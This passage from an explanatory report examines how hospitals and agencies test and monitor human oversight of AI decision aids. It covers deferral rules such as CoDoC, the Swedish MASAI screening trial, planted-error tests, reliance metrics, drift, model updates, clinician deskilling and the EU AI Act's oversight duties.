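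A radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's output can't over-rely on it. But the people who settle disagreements between her and the AI do see that output, and may favour or discount it for the same reasons as anyone else. Even double reading by people is not always independent. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) note in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* that in Britain the second reader can see the first reader's opinion.

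### Sending each case to whoever is likely to do better

When Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's predictions, this was an argument for giving each case to either the radiologist or the AI. A deferral rule makes that choice. Let *z* be the model's score for a case, *L*ₚ(*z*) the average loss when people decide cases with that score, *L*ₘ(*z*) the average loss when the model decides them, and *t* the cost of the person's time, all in the same units. The rule sends the case to the person if

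> *L*ₚ(*z*) + *t* < *L*ₘ(*z*)

A rule for assigning cases needs estimates of how well both the model and the person will do on them. Low model confidence alone is not enough reason to give a case to the person, who may do even worse on it.

Suppose a radiologist misses 30% of cancers and recalls 5% of healthy women, whatever the model's score. The table shows two groups of 1,000 women whom the model would not recall.

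| | Low scores | Middling scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, all missed by the model | 1 | 20 |
| Cancers the radiologist would find | 0.7 | 14 |
| Healthy women the radiologist would recall | 50 | 49 |
| False alarms per cancer found | 71 | 3.5 |

If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms and the radiologist's time is ignored, the rule sends middle scores to the radiologist and leaves low scores to the model. It may also leave very high scores to the model. For example, if 1,000 women have very high scores and half of them have cancer, the model might recall them all. Letting the radiologist decide instead would spare 475 healthy women a recall but miss 150 cancers.

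### How CoDoC learned when to defer

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues developed at Google and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns such a rule without changing the diagnostic model. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's decision, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It uses these to estimate how often the clinician and the model are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. The hospital chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease and false alarms, and CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician is estimated to do better under those weights.

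These estimates are unreliable when few patients have the disease. One American dataset had 26 cancers, so many different cut-offs fit the past cases equally well, and most will do worse on new cases. CoDoC smooths its estimates, so that each one also draws on cases with similar scores, and chooses the amount of smoothing by testing the rule on cases set aside. This worked better than a plain search for cut-offs on the small dataset, but made almost no difference on large ones.

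On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC chose between using the model's answer and deferring to normal double reading. It matched double reading in cancer detection, while recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The model was less accurate for women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more often for them although it had no information about age.

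Deferring to a clinician doesn't help when an AI system's scores can't identify the cases that the clinician would judge better. In a tuberculosis study, CoDoC decided whether a radiologist or one of five commercial AI systems should read chest X-rays from Dhaka to select people for a laboratory test. It reduced false positives for three of the systems but did not improve on the two most accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues then let the deferral rule learn from the test cases themselves, which should give it an unrealistic advantage. It still had almost nothing to gain, because the scores of those two systems did not identify any cases on which the radiologists would do better. A hospital can run the same test on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

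### Why a deferral rule goes out of date

A deferral rule is reliable only if people and the model keep performing as they did on the cases used to train it. Suppose that for some range of scores, the experienced staff in those cases were right 85% of the time and the model 80%, so the rule sends such cases to staff. If new staff are right only 75% of the time, the rule will still send them cases that the model would handle better. CoDoC coped with some variation between readers, as it improved results for every British reader in a test on readers whose decisions were not used to train it. But these readers worked in the same screening programme as those it was trained on, and had presumably had similar training.

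A change in the patients or the equipment can alter what a score means. The AI from the British test was less accurate on mammograms from an American screening centre that had not been part of its training. CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the radiologists there, but only after learning from local cases. As few as 40 were enough for some improvement. Relearning the rule may therefore take few cases, but this result does not show that a hospital can safely use a rule learned elsewhere.

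CoDoC's rule relies on estimates from radiologists reading an ordinary mix of mammograms, most of them normal. Once the rule is in use, radiologists receive mainly the doubtful ones. Cancer is more common among these, so the low-prevalence effect suggests that radiologists may miss fewer cancers, but they may also tire faster without easy cases. Over time they could get worse at recognizing normal variation, a skill that comes from reading thousands of healthy scans.

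Once cases are split between the model and people, nobody reads the model's cases, so the hospital stops learning how well people would have done on them. To keep the rule for splitting cases up to date, the hospital has to send a random sample of the model's cases to people as well.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC only on past cases, using decisions clinicians had already made. Researchers have to run such a system in a clinic to find out how people perform once software has divided up the work.

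### Risk scores in Swedish breast-cancer screening

The Swedish trial MASAI did this with a simpler rule, using the AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram on a scale of 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth received each score.

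| Score | Radiologists | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score only |
| 8–9 | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Top 1% | Two | As above, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

The design combines two of the orders described above. Radiologists could see the AI's overall risk score before they read the mammogram, but the software hid the marks showing where to look, and they were instructed to turn these on only at the end of the reading.

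Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. These include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
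| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms. The 44% refers to the number of readings, so the percentage of time saved could be higher or lower.

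The interval cancers matter most for safety, because they include tumours that a second reader might have caught. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase. The result therefore narrowly meets their standard, but it doesn't show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

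The AI group's higher sensitivity, meaning the share of all known cancers that screening found, may partly reflect cancers that would never have done any harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives. Reassuringly, many were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early tumours than the other group.

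MASAI tested splitting the cases together with the AI's marks on mammograms, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the split. The marks may have helped radiologists spot tumours regardless of how many people read each mammogram. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes, a single radiologist read each mammogram, and detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. MASAI also doesn't show whether a low score made radiologists less careful. All four sites used the same AI and the same make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening.

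Results from ordinary practice are similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Danish screening with AI found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 7.0, while false positives fell and radiologists' workload dropped by a third. Women were not randomly assigned to screening with AI, so other changes may explain part of these differences.

The saving depends on starting with two readers per mammogram. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, acknowledges in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI can save work only by speeding up the reading or by leaving some mammograms with no human reader. MASAI did not test the second option, in which no radiologist could catch a cancer that the AI missed.

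## Testing and monitoring whether errors are caught

MASAI followed more than 100,000 women for two years to find out whether one way of dividing screening work between radiologists and AI led to missed cancers. A hospital can't run a trial of that size for every model it buys, but it can show its staff outputs it knows are wrong and count how many they correct. It can also keep checking samples of real decisions once the model is in use.

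### A test before the model goes live

A basic test has five steps:

1. Collect recent local cases, and have experts settle the right answers without seeing the model's output.
2. Run the model, and keep some cases it gets right and some it gets wrong. If it makes too few errors, plant more by altering right outputs.
3. Have some staff decide the cases with the model, using the screens and time limits planned for real work.
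4. Have similar staff decide the same cases without the model, and score the model alone.
5. Report the correction rate and the wrongful override rate separately.

Errors planted to test staff should resemble the model's own. The model's past mistakes are the best source, including omissions and errors it made with high confidence, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Staff should know that some outputs are wrong, as they would at work, but not how many.

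Here are invented results from a test with 550 cases:

| | Right answers where the model was right (500 cases) | Right answers where the model was wrong (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 500 | 0 |
| Staff alone | 425 | 35 |
| Staff with the model | 495 | 30 |

The correction rate is 60% (30 of 50) and the wrongful override rate is 1% (5 of 500). The unaided group solved 35 of the 50 cases that the model got wrong, so seeing the model's answers reduced the number solved by five, an effect that neither rate shows.

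Overall accuracy in such a test is misleading because the test contains far more errors than ordinary work does. Staff with the model were right in 95.5% of the test cases and the model alone in 90.9%, so the staff seem to add more than four points. But if the model is wrong only 2% of the time at work, the formula for team accuracy, with the same two rates, gives 98.2% for staff with the model and 98.0% for the model alone. The real gain may be even smaller, since people probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

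*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the two rates should be reported separately. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who read only the overall figures might have thought explanations helped people catch errors.

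### How many errors are enough

Catching 30 of 50 planted errors gives a correction rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The hospital can't tell whether its staff miss a little over half of the errors or a little over a quarter. A narrower estimate takes many more errors, and waiting for natural ones takes a very large number of cases:

| Aim | Wrong outputs needed | Cases needed if the model is wrong 2% of the time |
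|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 60% correction rate to within about 13 points | 50 | 2,500 |
| Estimate it to within about 5 points | 370 | 18,500 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% | 150 in each group | 7,500 in each group |

The main argument for planting errors is that it makes testing faster and requires less expert work. A hospital can include 50 planted errors in a few days of testing, whereas 2,500 ordinary cases might take months, and experts would have to establish the right answer to every one.

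Measuring the wrongful override rate takes a large sample too. If the model errs in 2% of cases and staff correct 60% of those errors, they improve on the model's accuracy only if they wrongly override fewer than about 1.2% of its right outputs. Five wrong overrides in 500 right outputs give an interval of 0.4% to 2.3%. That range includes 1.2%, so the test in the example can't show whether staff improve on the model's accuracy. It can still detect a seriously high wrongful override rate, such as 10%.

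These figures assume 50 different errors and judgements that are largely independent. If ten doctors each judge the same five errors, the hospital's 50 judgements cover only five errors, and one unusually obvious error could raise the result by 20 points. It is better to use many errors and many readers than to collect many judgements of a few errors.

### Planting errors in real work

People behave differently when they know they are being tested, which is one reason to plant errors in live work. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The screener finds out straight away whether the weapon was real, and the bag goes no further until then.

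Planted errors are harder to use safely in medicine and welfare, where staff may act on them quickly. A physician who accepts a planted diagnosis may phone the patient or order a drug within minutes, and a caseworker may send an investigator to a family's home. Planting an error is defensible only if the software can reveal it before anyone acts on it and the delay is harmless. Otherwise, replaying old cases in a separate session is safer, even though staff will know that no patient is at risk.

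Live tests also change the staff behavior they measure. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and the hospital plants errors in another 2%, staff see errors twice as often as the model makes them. They may start to reject good outputs, as people seem to have done after the debugging exercise at Delft. Some may dismiss a real anomaly as "probably a test". But people may notice errors more easily when they are more common, so the planted ones might keep staff alert.

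Staff should agree in advance to be tested with planted errors, and should learn each result soon afterwards. Disciplining individuals over the results would be unfair and unwise, because someone who misses three of five errors may just have been unlucky. The hospital also has to remove every planted output from patients' records and from any data the developer uses to retrain the model.

### What the usual measures leave out

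The agreement rate, which is how often people's final decisions match the model's output, is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of whether people catch errors, because it doesn't depend on whether the output was right. The switch rate, which is how often people change their answer after seeing the model's advice, has the same flaw. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported the agreement rate and eight reported the switch rate.

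Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that do. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards:

> relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice
>
> relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

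In the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians started with a wrong answer and then saw a right one 171 times. They switched to the right answer in 110 of these cases, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) was 65%, which Chanda and colleagues reported as resistance to wrong advice. These ratios isolate the influence of the advice, but they use only 219 of the 736 decisions, so they can't replace the correction rate.

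A high RSR can also result from participants' stubbornness. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews, with an AI that was right on half of the reviews they saw.

| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| AI's answer with influential words highlighted | 38.9% | 69.5% |

They read the RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But a review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who didn't keep their right answer must have switched to the wrong one. People who saw only the AI's answer therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, compared with 30% for right advice. They hardly distinguished between right and wrong advice and were mostly reluctant to change their minds. With highlighting, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31%, which is somewhat better, although the rise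 in RAIR was only just significant (*p* = 0.05).

Asking doctors for their own answer before they see the model's output also changes how they work. If the hospital plans to show the output as soon as a case opens, this test will probably overstate how many errors doctors catch. Using a separate group of doctors who work without the model avoids this problem, but it doesn't show what any one doctor in the aided group would have said alone.

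### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

Neither ratio measures how well the staff could have done with the information they had. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker that sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. This ideal decision-maker can still be wrong, because it has only that information.

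In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, staff and a model each choose between two answers. They agree on 800 cases and are right on 770 of those. Of the 200 cases where they disagree, 100 involve scans from an old machine, and the staff are right on 60 of these and the model on 40. The other 100 involve scans from a new machine, and the model is right on 90 of these and the staff on 10.

| How someone settles the 200 disagreements | Right decisions in 1,000 |
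|---|---|
| Always follows the staff's answer | 840 |
| Always follows the model | 900 |
| Follows the staff on the old machine and the model on the new one | 920 |
| Follows the model on 150, chosen as well as possible | 910 |
| Follows the model on 150, chosen at random | 885 |
| Follows the model on 100, chosen at random | 870 |

The baseline is 900 correct decisions, the best result from always following the same source. The benchmark is 920, which requires following the model in 100 of the disagreements. If real staff follow it in 150 and get 885 decisions right, they fall 35 short of the benchmark. They lose 10 by following the model too often, since even the best choice of 150 disagreements would give only 910. They lose the other 25 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They divide each by the gap between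 benchmark and baseline (20 here) so that results from different experiments can be compared.

A manager who saw staff following the model in 75% of disagreements, when the ideal is 50%, might tell them to trust it less. If they obeyed without learning about the old machine, they still wouldn't be able to tell the two kinds of scan apart, and they would drop to 870.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the law-school questions from the experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was almost always the better judge. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even perfect use of the AI would have shown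 little complementarity. A hospital can use unaided answers to compare its own benchmark and baseline before it pays for training.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. Treating each case as unique amounts to judging with hindsight, which sets the benchmark too high, while grouping similar cases discards information and sets it too low. Guo and colleagues calculate both estimates. Their method also covers only a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's, so it doesn't account for people who see that both are wrong and find a third answer.

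Even a good measure can't make up for an artificial task. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review presented at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, argues that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decision-making. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, about 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise, and few followed how reliance developed over time. Published correction rates are therefore a poor substitute for a test with the hospital's own staff and cases.

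### Override rates in daily use

Once a model is in use, the software can count how often staff override it. This takes almost no effort, but like the agreement rate, the override rate doesn't measure how many errors staff correct. Two wards that both override 5% of outputs may correct very different numbers of errors.

Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. A fall from 6% to 2% could mean that the model has improved, the cases have become easier, or staff have stopped checking, so it is a reason to look at the decisions themselves.

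To do that, someone has to review random samples of both overridden and accepted outputs without knowing what the model or the staff decided. Reviewing only the overrides would miss the errors that staff let through. Those errors are rare. In the invented test above, a 2% error rate and a 60% correction rate leave eight uncaught errors per 1,000 cases. An expert who reviews 500 accepted outputs will find about four on average, but could easily find one or eight by chance. The hospital can find more by sampling heavily from cases that fit known failure patterns, but it still needs a purely random sample as well.

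### Drift

A model's accuracy can decline even when the model stays the same, because the patients, the equipment or the way staff record information may change. Researchers call these changes drift. Software can detect some of them without the correct answers, for example by comparing the ages of this month's patients with last year's. But a change in patients may not reduce accuracy, and accuracy can fall while the patients look the same, so measuring it requires cases with known correct answers.

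Staff are unlikely to notice a gradual decline by themselves, so the hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. Suppose it checks 500 outputs each quarter from a model that is normally wrong 2% of the time, so it expects ten errors. If it investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about one out of 20 quarters. It has about an 85% chance of noticing within a quarter if the error rate doubles to 4%, but only about a 43% chance if the rate rises to 3%.

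The people using the model also change. New staff arrive who have never done the job without it, and experienced staff get used to it. Repeating the planted-error test every year or so would show whether the correction rate has fallen.

### Updates that break what people have learned

Replacing a model with a more accurate one can lead its users to make worse decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, where she has no reason to look for them.

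They measure how far an update preserves what users rely on:

> compatibility = cases that both the old and the new model get right / cases that the old model got right

To test whether compatibility matters, the researchers hired online workers to play a game in which an AI helped them label objects as defective or not. Players could accept the AI's answer, earning four cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. To make money, they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

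Players earned more when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they had to learn the AI's failures again and earned less than players whose AI had stayed at 80%. The game probably exaggerates this effect because, by design, only knowledge of the AI's failures counted, whereas doctors can also draw on their medical knowledge.

In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues retrained models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. All the models improved, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Developers can increase compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily during training, but this reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues found that fitting the penalty to individual users improved this trade-off by around 20% on average.

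An update can have a high compatibility score and still be unsafe. If the doctor's old model was right on 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one makes all of its 20 errors among those 950, compatibility is 98%, but all 20 errors are new to her. Before an update, a hospital should run both versions on the same set of cases, list the cases that only the new version gets wrong, and tell staff if they have anything in common. It should also retest the notes about the old version's failures.

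### Whether people lose the skill to check

All of this assumes that staff could still do the job without the model. The best-known evidence that they may not be able to comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors at four centres had begun to use software that marks possible polyps on the live video. The study covered only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

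Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They took this as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior".

However, the study did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, and *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the season, a general trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. If doctors tended to switch the software on for patients who were likely to have polyps, for example, the examinations done without it would contain fewer polyps to find. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. Doctors used to a prompt may instead have looked less carefully when it was missing, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

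Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after its removal (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With AI | After removal |
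|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial makes a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely but can't exclude a smaller one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer after the software was removed. The Norwegian trial included polyps that were not adenomas in its count, while the Polish study did not.

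Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

Whether losing a skill matters depends on the tool that replaces it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that few people worry about losing mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable and support broader abilities, including the critical reasoning that people need to judge the models' answers. As a precaution, organizations can measure staff's unaided accuracy before introducing a model, then keep a random share of the work unaided where that is safe. The unaided work gives staff practice and shows whether their accuracy is falling.

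### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The design must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when people use the system's recommendations to make decisions. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

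These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include many systems in courts, policing and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

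Awareness of automation bias offers little protection. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training but did much worse when given flawed recommendations. Article 14 sets no minimum correction rate, so an organisation could provide an override button and a training course without finding out whether anyone catches errors. However, a regulator might reasonably ask for evidence that oversight is "effective".

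### Does a duty to oversee make people safer?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that such duties can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and objected that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Having a human in the process reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker instead of the agency that bought the software or the company that made it.

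Much of the evidence on correction rates supports his first objection. The second is harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms a government would have rejected if it could not promise human review. It is still plausible, because an agency can respond to any question about errors by saying that a person always decides, whether or not that person catches any.

One reason to keep the duties is that removing them would not improve the models. Call workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and they could act on this only because they had the authority to override the scores. A human decision-maker can also hear objections from the people affected, which matters even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Catching a third of the errors may be well worth the trouble if each error is a missed tumour and wrong overrides do little harm.

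Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. He does not propose leaving algorithms unsupervised, and these requirements answer most of the objections to his argument. Planted-error tests could supply part of the evidence. If a test found that staff correct 40% of a model's errors, the agency would have to defend using a system in which the other 60% still affect people.

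Such a test is hardest to run in courts, where Green's concern is greatest. A court can't plant a prediction it knows to be wrong, as a hospital can with a diagnosis, because nobody knows the right answer for a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail. But a court could plant a wrong calculation in old case files and count how many judges notice. For example, it could replace the counts of past records with zeros, as the fault in Allegheny County did.
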